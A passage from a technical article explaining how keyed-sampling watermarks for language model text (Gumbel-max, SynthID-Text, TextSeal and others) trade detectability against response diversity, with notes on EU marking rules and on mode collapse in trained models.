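| Weakly | One whole response $y$ | $\mathbb{E}_k[P_W(y\mid k)]=P(y)$ |
| Strongly | Any number $N$ of responses together | $\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^N P_W(y_i\mid k_i)\right]=\prod_{i=1}^N P(y_i)$ |

The Gumbel-max watermark always meets the condition for one token. It meets the condition for one response if no window repeats within that response, or if the sampler uses fresh randomness when one does. It fails the condition for many responses once two responses share a key.

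To measure how far a sampler with a fixed key is from the original model, Wu and colleagues use total variation distance, which is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions. Under Gumbel-max, each key puts all the probability on one token $t$. The overlap with the model's distribution is then $P(t)$, and since token $t$ wins for a fraction $P(t)$ of keys, the average distance is

$$1-\sum_t P(t)^2.$$

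For A, B and C this is $1-0.38=0.62$, which is also the chance that two fresh draws differ. The same formula holds for inverse transform sampling. Greedy decoding is closer to the model by this measure, at 0.5, although it never produces B or C. The measure is computed for one key at a time, so it doesn't reflect how a watermark's answers vary across keys.

The team then proves that some distance is unavoidable. Let $F_k(t)$ be the probability that a watermark gives token $t$ under key $k$. Two responses that start from the same prompt and key both begin with $t$ with probability $\mathbb{E}_k[F_k(t)^2]$, whereas two independent responses would do so with probability $P(t)^2$. If the watermark preserves the probability of single tokens, then $P(t)=\mathbb{E}_k[F_k(t)]$, and the difference is

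$$\mathbb{E}_k[F_k(t)^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_k[F_k(t)]\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}_k[F_k(t)].$$

The joint distribution is preserved only if this variance is zero, so $F_k(t)$ must be the same for every key. The key then has no effect on the text, and a detector can't detect the watermark. Under Gumbel-max, $F_k(\text{A})$ is 1 for half of all keys and 0 for the other half. Its variance is 0.25, so both responses begin with A half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to extend the argument to any number of responses.

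The proof applies to every watermark in which the key affects a token's probability, however slightly. It depends on two responses using the same key at the same point. In practice, this happens because people send the same prompts and models repeat common phrases. Wu and colleagues argue that it must happen because the number of keys is finite, but a five-token window with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $3\times10^{23}$ possible values, so no service will run out of them.

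### Adding more secret keys

An operator could keep $M$ secret keys and pick one at random for each response. The detector would then have to try every key and flag a text if any matched. If the tests are independent and each wrongly flags an unwatermarked text with probability $p$, false alarms accumulate as they did for the safety judge, and the overall rate is $1-(1-p)^M$. With $p$ at 1% and a thousand keys, the detector would flag nearly every unwatermarked text. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must stay finite and that collisions are therefore inevitable. They concede that their result might not apply to a scheme with an unlimited supply of keys.

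Using a moderate number of keys harms detection less than the formula suggests, because the detector can raise its threshold. For the text with 100 uncertain tokens, a thousand keys raise the threshold for 1% false alarms from 125 to about 149, and a million raise it to about 167. The average watermarked score of 178 is above both. With a thousand keys, two responses to the same prompt would share a key only one time in a thousand. However, the detector has to do a thousand times as much work, and short or predictable texts don't score far enough above the original threshold to allow for a higher one.

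### A hundred responses to each prompt

Wu and colleagues tested the theory with BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters that summarised news articles. They measured perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. With one summary per article, the average perplexity was almost the same with the Gumbel-max watermark (6.35) as without it (6.42).

They then generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they calculated the absolute difference between the average perplexity of the watermarked responses and that of the unwatermarked ones, then averaged these differences over the prompts. The result was 1.89 for Gumbel-max, compared with 0.30 between two unwatermarked runs. In a translation task with another model, the difference in BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation, was 5.64, compared with 0.77.

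Repetition alone can explain nearly all of these gaps, so they don't mean that the watermarked texts were worse. As with a reused seed, 100 identical responses are no more informative than one. The gap between their average and the average of 100 independent responses should therefore be about $\sqrt{1.01/0.02}\approx7.1$ times the gap between two averages of 100 independent responses. The measured ratios are 6.2 for perplexity and 7.3 for BLEU. Some prompts got an unusually good response and others an unusually bad one, and every user who sent the same prompt got the same response.

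These experiments used models that are now old, including BART-large and Llama 2. The exact gaps would differ on a current model, but the theorems don't depend on which model computes the probabilities. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) later turned the measurement into a test for watermarks in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*. The test subtracts the gap between two unwatermarked runs and bounds the risk of a false alarm.

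### The beta-watermark and its trade-off

The key doesn't have to determine the token completely. An older method, called permute-reweight, uses the key to shuffle the tokens along a segment of length 1, where each token's length is its probability. It then removes everything in the first half, doubles the probabilities in the second half and draws a token with fresh randomness. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the order A, B, C removes A and gives B 0.6 and C 0.4. In the order C, B, A, only A remains. Averaged over all orders, the probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

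Wu and colleagues' beta-watermark keeps some of the first half, giving it a total probability of $\beta$ and the other half $1-\beta$. With $\beta=0$ it is the same as permute-reweight, and with $\beta=0.5$ the watermark vanishes. In the table, the first two columns of numbers are calculations for A, B and C. The perplexity gaps come from the team's summarisation test, and the detection rates come from about 2,000 texts generated by Llama 2.

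| Sampler | Distance from the model under one key | Chance that two same-key answers agree | Perplexity gap | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.62 | 1 | 1.89 | Not in this test |
| Beta-watermark, $\beta=0$ | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 94.7% |
| Beta-watermark, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 89.1% |
| Beta-watermark, $\beta=0.3$ | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 40.7% |
| No watermark | 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1% |

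Restoring nearly all of the model's variety cut detection from 94.7% to 40.7%. Moving from Gumbel-max to $\beta=0$ closed most of the perplexity gap, and the detector still usually found the watermark. An operator may therefore be able to recover much of the variety with fairly little loss of detection, and lose a lot of detection only when restoring the rest. Google and Meta also put some randomness back in SynthID-Text and TextSeal, the watermarks they designed for production use.

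*GumbelSoft* instead restores variety with a second random draw. It adds the keyed Gumbel noise to the logits as usual, but then samples from the softmax of the sums divided by a temperature, rather than taking the largest sum. As a result, the watermark no longer preserves even a single token's probability when averaged over keys. With two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the likelier one is chosen on average 82% of the time instead of 90%. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) analyses a similar modification.

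### A random starting point

Kuditipudi and colleagues replace the window with a long list of random numbers shared by the company and the detector. The sampler starts each response at a randomly chosen place in the list. The text of the response doesn't affect which numbers come next, so repeated phrases don't cause loops. The detector isn't given the starting point, so it compares the text with every part of the list and looks for an unusually good match.

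Responses are as independent as ordinary samples as long as no two use the same part of the list. A longer list makes overlaps rarer. With 10,000 numbers and responses of 100 tokens, two responses overlap about 2% of the time, and ten responses contain at least one overlapping pair more than half of the time. Readers wouldn't notice most overlaps, because the shared numbers fall at different positions in the two texts. Two responses to the same prompt are identical only if they start at the same place in the list, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The list also limits the model to 10,000 different responses per prompt, just as choosing from 10,000 seeds would.

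The impossibility result still applies to this scheme, which only postpones the collisions. A longer list postpones them further, but the detector's running time grows in proportion to the list's length, and detection requires somewhat more text. In return, the watermark survives editing well. With two older models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector could find it from 35 tokens even after random replacement, insertion or deletion of 40% to 50% of them. The results were weaker for Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that writes more predictable text. At the same 1% level, the detector found the watermark in only about a quarter of its responses, which had a median length of about 100 tokens.

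Using the same list of random numbers for all prompts can also distort an evaluation with one response per prompt. Wu, Cui and colleagues tested both versions of this watermark on 1,000 translation prompts. The Gumbel-max version scored 20.5 BLEU, the inverse transform sampling version 18.0, and the unwatermarked model 20.2. A watermark that preserves the distribution of single responses shouldn't lower the average score. The 18.0 may be low because every prompt used the same unlucky list.

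### The undetectable watermark

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter goal. No efficient program without the key should be able to tell the watermarked model from the original, even by sending the same prompt repeatedly. A scheme keyed by token position alone would give the same answer every time, and the paper presents it only as a first step that works for a single response. Wu and colleagues (2024), however, describe the paper's scheme as keyed this way.

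To handle many responses, the sampler needs a separate identifier for each one to combine with the secret key. The scheme uses the opening of the response as this identifier. If the identifier were a counter, the detector would have to try every value the counter had ever had. A random number would have to appear in the response for the detector to know it, and printing it there would change the text.

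The full scheme first encodes every token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, so that each step is a choice between 0 and 1. It then proceeds in two stages:

1. The sampler draws bits with fresh randomness and no watermark. After each bit $x_i$, it adds $-\log_2 p_i(x_i)$ to a running total, where $p_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to that bit. This total, the empirical entropy, measures how much chance has gone into the text so far.
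2. When the total reaches a chosen level $\lambda$, the sampler stores the text so far as $r$. From then on, it sets the bit at position $j$ to 1 if $F_K(r,j)\le p_j(1)$, and to 0 otherwise.

The second stage is inverse transform sampling with keyed numbers. The detector tries every possible opening of the text as $r$ and checks whether the remaining bits fit the resulting numbers better than they would by chance.

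An opening with $\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy has a probability of at most $2^{-\lambda}$, so two responses to the same prompt share an opening with at most that probability. With $\lambda=128$, a common security level in cryptography, this is less than one in $10^{38}$. The impossibility proof assumes that two responses use the same key at the same point, which this scheme avoids. The responses start from identical conditions at the first token, but the sampler doesn't use the key until after the opening, when they almost certainly differ.

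Strictly speaking, the joint distribution still changes. After enough responses, on the order of $2^{64}$ for $\lambda=128$, some openings could coincide, and those responses would then continue identically. Christ and colleagues therefore promise only that no efficient program can notice the difference, and even this promise depends on the security of the pseudorandom function. Wu, Cui and colleagues later proved that no detectable watermark preserves the model's distribution when the same prompt is repeated under a fixed key. The two results are compatible because the later theorem concerns exact preservation under unlimited queries.

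The drawback is that much text carries no watermark. If every token is as uncertain as the choice among A, B and C, each supplies about 1.5 bits, so an opening of 128 bits takes about 86 tokens. Real text is often more predictable, so the opening would be longer, and many answers would end before the watermark began. Christ and colleagues prove that any undetectable watermark must leave low-entropy responses unmarked.

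Detection also takes a lot of text, because the entropy it requires grows as $\lambda\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the text's length in bits. With the paper's threshold, $\lambda=128$ and the same uncertain tokens, the average score would pass the threshold only after about 260,000 tokens. With $\lambda=20$, about 6,400 tokens would be enough, but openings could start to coincide after roughly a thousand responses. The threshold is this high to make false alarms almost impossible, and an operator who accepted more false alarms could detect much shorter texts.

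The watermark is also easy to damage, because changing one token in the opening changes every number after it. A modified version starts a new opening whenever the text has accumulated enough new entropy, so the detector can work with a fragment. But as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, replacing any token in one block still breaks the watermark in the next.

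## SynthID-Text and TextSeal, which put randomness back

A popular chatbot can hardly give everyone the same answer to the same question, and the undetectable scheme needs more text than most answers contain. As a compromise, Google's SynthID-Text and Meta's TextSeal keep the keyed numbers that depend on the last few tokens but restore some fresh randomness to the choice of each token.

### Tournament sampling

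*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, which picks each token through a knockout tournament. The sampler draws the contestants from the model's distribution with fresh randomness. For each round, the secret key and the last four tokens determine a new score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The higher-scoring token in each match advances, and a fresh coin flip settles ties. The winner of the final round goes into the text.

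In a single round where the keyed scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, the sampler draws two candidates, and B wins if at least one of them is B. This has probability $1-0.7^2=0.51$, while A wins with probability 0.35 and C with 0.14. Under another key, B may score 0 and win with probability below 0.3. Averaged over all keys, the probabilities of A, B and C are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

This average is exact only when each match has two candidates. Google also offers a version with more candidates per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the model's probabilities and lowers quality somewhat.

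A tournament with $m$ rounds starts with $2^m$ candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can avoid this by calculating how each round changes the probabilities,

$$p'(v)=p(v)\Big(1+g(v)-\sum_u p(u)\,g(u)\Big),$$

where $g(v)$ is the keyed score of token $v$ in that round. It then draws one token from the final probabilities. On Google's hardware, 30 rounds made a 7-billion-parameter model 0.57% slower.

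The detector recalculates the scores of each token in a text and averages them. In unwatermarked text, the average is about 0.5. In text made up of choices like A, B and C, the first round's scores average 0.655. In general, a round's average score is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-S),$$

where $S$ is the chance that two answers with the same key would agree if the tournament had stopped just before that round. Later rounds therefore add less and less evidence, because the earlier ones have already concentrated the probability on a few tokens.

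More rounds also leave less variety. Two answers agree with probability 0.38 before the first round, 0.43 after one round, 0.48 after two, about 0.75 after ten and about 0.95 after 30. At a single step, a 30-round tournament is therefore almost as predictable as the Gumbel-max watermark, but the small chance of a difference adds up over a response. Two responses would stay identical through 20 such choices only about 36% of the time. Once one token differs, the windows that follow it differ too, and the two responses no longer share their keyed scores.

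### Masking repeated windows

To avoid loops, SynthID-Text also switches to fresh randomness when a window repeats. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking. The sampler keeps a record of used windows, and the parameter $K$ sets how many responses that record covers.

With $K=1$, the sampler clears its memory after each response, so the watermark is distortion-free for one response but not for several. With $K=2$, the memory also covers the previous response. If a user sends the same prompt twice in a row, the second response then begins with a window that the sampler has already used, so the sampler draws the first token with fresh randomness. It resumes watermarking only when the response reaches a window that the first one didn't contain.

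In general, masking over $K$ responses preserves the joint distribution of $K$ consecutive responses. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' impossibility theorem because the sampler never repeats a combination of key and window within those responses.

With a large $K$, the service has to store and search a longer history. That history soon contains most of the windows found in common phrases, so less of each response is watermarked. The history would have to be very long to help ordinary users. If a service answers a million prompts an hour, protecting someone who repeats a question after an hour requires a $K$ of about a million.

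Dathathri and colleagues used $K=1$ in most of their experiments and accepted somewhat less diverse responses to the same prompt. The open-source version described on Google's *SynthID* page for developers measures the history in tokens instead of responses.

### Twenty million responses, rated one at a time

Google tested the watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

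This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make individual answers worse, but we can learn almost nothing from it about variety, because each rating concerns one response. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and users like A 90% of the time, B 80% and C 50%. With fresh randomness, 79% of ratings are positive. If a key instead gives each prompt only one answer, however many people ask, then across many such prompts half get A, 30% get B and 20% get C, so 79% of ratings are still positive. Even the plain Gumbel-max watermark could have passed this test. Some users who asked for a second answer and got a similar one might have complained, but they would hardly have changed the total.

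A smaller study has the same limitation. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in any of five aspects of quality, but they saw only one answer of each kind per question. Measuring a loss of variety requires comparing several responses to the same prompt. When Dathathri and colleagues did this, they found that SynthID-Text and the Gumbel-max watermark both reduced diversity.

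### Switching between two keys

Meta's TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues released in May 2026, keeps the Gumbel-max rule and adds a second secret key. At every step, the sampler uses the second key with probability $\alpha$ and the first key otherwise. It makes each choice with fresh randomness, so it can generate different responses to the same prompt.

Two responses that have been identical so far use the same key at the next step with probability $\theta=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$, and then they pick the same token. If they use different keys, they agree only as often as two fresh draws would. For A, B and C, the chance of agreement is therefore

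$$\theta+(1-\theta)\times 0.38.$$

The detector can't determine which key produced a token, so it calculates a score with each key and takes a weighted average. This loses up to half of the keyed evidence, but it also reduces the noise. Sander and colleagues show that the net effect multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt\theta$, so a text must be $1/\theta$ times as long to give the same confidence.

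| Use of the second key | Chance that two answers agree | Chance that ten answers include C | Text needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (plain Gumbel-max) | 1 | 0.20 | 1× |
| 10% of the time | 0.888 | 0.30 | 1.22× |
| 50% of the time | 0.69 | 0.36 | 2× |
| Fresh randomness, no watermark | 0.38 | 0.89 | – |

As the third column shows, with two keys, at most two different tokens can follow a given text, however many times someone asks. If C is a harmful one-word answer and neither key picks it, repeated testing will never find it. Long responses are much less restricted because each uncertain step can double the number of possible texts, giving up to about a billion after 30 such steps.

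Choosing a key at every step also works better than choosing one for each response. If each response used one of two keys throughout, a prompt could have only two answers.

This two-key arrangement suits speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model accepts or replaces them. TextSeal uses the first key for the proposals and the second for the replacements, so it needs no separate coin flip to choose between them. The mix of keys depends on how often the main model rejects a proposal, which varies with the subject.

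### Four ways to restore variety

Sander and colleagues compared two-key switching with three other ways to add randomness to the Gumbel-max watermark. They generated two responses to each of 1,000 questions with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and measured how varied the responses were with Self-BLEU, a score that is lower when two texts share fewer short word sequences.

One alternative, stochastic mixing, combines each keyed number with a random coin flip. It was consistently a poor choice because its responses were much more alike than those of other methods that were about as easy to detect.

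Another option is to switch the watermark off for some tokens. In the A, B, C example, skipping a random 10% of tokens gives an agreement of 0.882 and requires 23% more text, which is almost the same trade-off as using a second key 10% of the time. Skipping every token restores all of the variety but removes the watermark, while two keys can't bring the agreement below 0.69.

A more selective method first picks a token by the Gumbel-max rule and checks the keyed number $R$ that helped it win. If $R$ is low, the token adds little evidence of a watermark, so the sampler can replace it with a fresh draw and lose little of that evidence. The team's version replaces the token when $R$ is below $\tau^{p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability. Every chosen token then has the same probability $\tau$ of being replaced, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A fixed cutoff would distort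 the distribution, because likely tokens can win with lower values of $R$ and would be replaced more often. For example, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would change the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.858 and 0.142.

This selective method and two-key switching gave the best combinations of variety and detection. The selective method was slightly better when the watermark was strongest, but Meta chose two-key switching, mainly because it fits speculative decoding.

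### Benchmarks and human comparisons

TextSeal had almost no effect on the average score across 12 benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. Qwen 3.5-27B scored 70.6% with and without it at temperature 0.6, and 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it at temperature 1.

The watermarked model did worse on the coding benchmark HumanEval, scoring 93.3% instead of 97.0% at the lower temperature and 94.5% instead of 98.2% at the higher one. It solved six fewer of the 164 problems each time. Every solution that failed only with the watermark was missing an import of a standard Python module. When Sander and colleagues repeated some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys, the scores varied by at least as much as these differences, so they don't attribute the drop to the watermark.

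A shared key could explain why the same mistake kept occurring. The window covers only three tokens, and many solutions probably start with the same three. They would then all get the same random numbers for the next token, and an unlucky key could make the import line less likely every time. As when one seed is used for every question, the errors would look systematic in a single run but average out over many keys.

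TextSeal's human comparison used a different model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three people compared a watermarked and an unwatermarked answer to each question. The majority preferred the watermarked answer for 643 questions and the unwatermarked one for 620, and the other 4,737 were ties. The overall result was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points, but the Arabic results alone were not. Like Google's ratings, these comparisons can't show a loss of variety.

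Another of the team's experiments suggests that added randomness can improve single responses. A 14-billion-parameter model attempted 5,000 maths problems under each watermark, and the team kept the solutions that were complete, correct, free of long repetitions and useful for training a smaller model. The team kept 39.8% with plain Gumbel-max, 47.0% with TextSeal, 48.2% with SynthID-Text and 48.0% without a watermark. Plain Gumbel-max probably did worse because long chains of reasoning repeat phrases, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop.

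Sander and colleagues acknowledge that TextSeal loses some diversity, which could matter for brainstorming or for best-of-N selection, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the best. They add that training has already made many reasoning models' answers less varied, so the watermark may have less variety to remove.

### Why Google and Meta disagree

Dathathri and colleagues, testing their own company's design, found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel-max watermark in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures, and that it offered a better balance between detection and diversity. Sander and colleagues, also testing their own company's design, found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text on both detection and diversity at every setting they compared.

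| | Google's comparison | Meta's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-based watermark | Plain Gumbel-max | TextSeal, with two keys |
| Models | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | Qwen 3.5-27B |
| SynthID-Text rounds | 30 | 2 to 20 |
| Window | 4 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Detector for SynthID-Text | Trained on examples | Fixed statistical test |

The two findings on variety are compatible, because Google compared its watermark with one that always repeats itself, while Meta had modified the repeating one to prevent the repetition.

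The disagreement about detection is harder to resolve because the results depend on the detector, and Google and Meta used different ones. Google's Bayesian detector learns from watermarked and unwatermarked texts to estimate the probability that a new text has a watermark. Google tested it on answers to the same kind of questions it had used for development, which favours a trained detector. Meta tested SynthID-Text with a fixed detector that averages the keyed scores, giving more weight to the early rounds.

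Sander and colleagues give good reasons for this choice. A trained detector can't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, which matters if a false alarm could lead to an accusation of cheating. They also found that its accuracy dropped sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text. They describe Google's detector as not open source and couldn't reproduce its results. But according to Google's developer page, a Bayesian detector is available on GitHub and in the Transformers library, so another team could retry the comparison.

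Meta also gave its own watermark an advantage. TextSeal's detector uses a second language model to estimate how uncertain each token was, and gives uncertain tokens more weight. In the experiment with 5,000 maths problems, the team measured detection on a scale where each extra point means a tenfold smaller chance of a false alarm. Plain Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, which had simpler detectors without this weighting, averaged 14.9 and 14.4, while TextSeal reached 33.2. A second key can only weaken the signal, so the weighting must account for nearly all of TextSeal's lead over plain Gumbel-max.

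These results show that a more sensitive detector can allow more varied text, because an operator can weaken the watermark and still detect it. They don't establish which sampler is better.

Meta has since replaced the coin flip. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) call it suboptimal because the detector must average two scores without knowing which key the sampler used. At equal variety and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the new version detects 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers. It performs comparably to textGrain, a watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain combines Gumbel noise with a further random draw to reduce repetition, and an adjustable "entropy budget" sets how much randomness it keeps.

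### European rules and current use

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can read. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives December 2 as the deadline for older models.

The law doesn't require keyed sampling. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists watermarking as one of five approaches, alongside structural marking, metadata, logging and detectors that look for signs of AI writing. But according to the law firm Freshfields, a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to comply with the law requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes logging optional. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, including several other major AI companies. The code therefore pushes providers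 towards keyed sampling, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use.

SynthID-Text has spread beyond Gemini as a result. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and many older ones. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through the API or another company's cloud. The watermark may be unreliable with some older models, such as Opus 4.6, if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

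Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned a more selective rollout. It would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers anywhere choose whether to turn on textGrain. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages.

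This difference matters to evaluators who use an API to look for rare answers. They can leave the watermark off with OpenAI's models, but Claude's answers may share keyed numbers, in which case the usual calculation for independent draws could overstate the chance of finding a failure. Anthropic reports that the watermark had no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, and it cites Google's ratings of single responses. It hasn't published the strength of its version, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) treats this as an open question. Without the number of rounds and the length of the masking history, an outsider can't calculate how many independent draws 300 answers from Claude are equivalent to.

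## Mode collapse and random strings given to the model as input

A shared seed or watermark key hides variety that the model still has, but some models have little variety in the first place. Training can concentrate most of a model's probability on a few responses, which is called mode collapse, and then even fresh randomness keeps producing much the same answer. *SimpleStrat* reports that a chatbot asked to play rock paper scissors chose "rock" 99 times out of 100.

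Changing only the seed helps show whether a repeated answer comes from the fixed seed or from the model. Suppose seed 42 gives answer A, and the tester then tries ten new seeds. The chance that all ten also give A is about 0.1% if A has probability 0.5, and about 90% if A has probability 0.99. The test works only if the seed affects sampling. Under greedy decoding or a plain Gumbel-max watermark, a new seed changes nothing, so the tester would wrongly blame the model.

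With longer answers, the tester has to compare ideas as well as words. Reusing a seed repeats a text word for word, but a collapsed model given new seeds usually expresses the same idea in different words.

### Models that repeat themselves and one another

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for this kind of sameness with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The team used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about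 success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine words.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Pairs like these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

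Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. At that average rate, a model would choose the river in all ten of ten independent draws only 20% of the time, so someone who asks ten times will probably see another metaphor. People might also converge on the river, a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

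Some evidence of mode collapse doesn't depend on embeddings. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a test in which they list words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families tested.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

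Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers for training. They model a rating as the answer's real merit plus a bonus for sounding familiar:

$$\text{rating}(y)=m(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y),$$

where $m(y)$ is the merit of answer $y$ and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it before this training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured familiarity. Raters therefore preferred the more typical answer.

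Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the expected rating while charging a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Among equally good answers, the best solution to this trade-off is

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This is the formula for sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 5, the probabilities of answers A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Ten fresh draws then contain 1.6 distinct answers on average, instead of 2.86.

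In this one-token example, sampling at temperature 5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. This doesn't work for long texts, because a high temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every step. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different responses in a set, and counted only responses close to the model's usual quality. For stories by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the score was 5.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 3, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, it fell to 0.44 because so few stories were coherent.

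Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by one model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of its training. The score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and only the preference stage reduced it. After that stage, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers that all had the same meaning, which isn't always a fault because the questions are factual. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also points to alignment training, and adds that sameness can be useful, for instance when a model more consistently writes efficient code.

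The decoding method further reduces diversity. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared text from the open model OLMo with its training data. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 71% in the training text, 52% in text generated with top-p sampling, and 28% in text generated with greedy decoding.

### Random letters instead of random sampling

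Greedy decoding turns a prompt $x$ into a fixed response, $y=g(x)$. If random text $r$ precedes the prompt, the response becomes $y=g(r,x)$, which can vary with $r$ even though decoding uses no random numbers. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to use such prefixes. They call the prefix a "seed", but the network reads it as text, whereas an ordinary seed only affects the sampler.

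They designed four small tasks in which a program can check whether an answer is correct and new. In the first, an invisible family tree has five parents with 500 children each. The model sees examples that name two siblings and then their parent, and has to write new ones. The parent comes last, but the model needs to settle on it at the start or the children won't match, much as a comedian needs the punchline before the set-up. The second task is to name three points in a network that are all connected to one another. In the other two, the model writes a shuffled list of connections that form a closed circle or a single line when put in order. The score is

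$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data}}{\text{number of outputs}}.$$

During training, ten random capital letters, unrelated to the example, preceded each example. At test time, the model received a new string of ten letters, one of about $1.4\times10^{14}$ possible strings.

With greedy decoding, the new prefixes produced many different correct answers. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, random prefixes gave the highest scores of any method. Without them, the model scored close to zero even with temperature sampling, because it had collapsed onto very few answers. For GPT-2, which is even smaller, adding a prefix never lowered the score at any fixed temperature.

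In two of GPT-2's four tasks, though, the advantage over temperature sampling depended on top-k truncation, which limited the sampler to the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The family task has about 1.25 million possible ordered pairs of siblings. If each child is one token, a sampler with only 50 choices for each child can reach at most 2,500 of those pairs. A new prefix can change which 50 tokens are available, but an operator could get some of the same benefit by removing the truncation.

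Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why a prefix of meaningless letters works so well. They suggest that it lets the model follow one plan from the start, whereas without a prefix the model has to account for many plans at every token. Longer prefixes helped more. On the family task, they made the outputs more varied but didn't stop the model from copying its training data.

The method also requires special training, and its benefits may not carry over to ordinary writing. In a test on news summaries, the prefixes had no effect on diversity, perhaps because a good summary leaves little room for choice. *Moir* (2026) found a large effect without special training, but the model was given no request. Over 52% of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's outputs began with the same token, and putting one random token in front reduced the most common opening to 0.66% of outputs. This doesn't establish that a random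 token would vary the answers to a question.

### Asking a model to write its own random string

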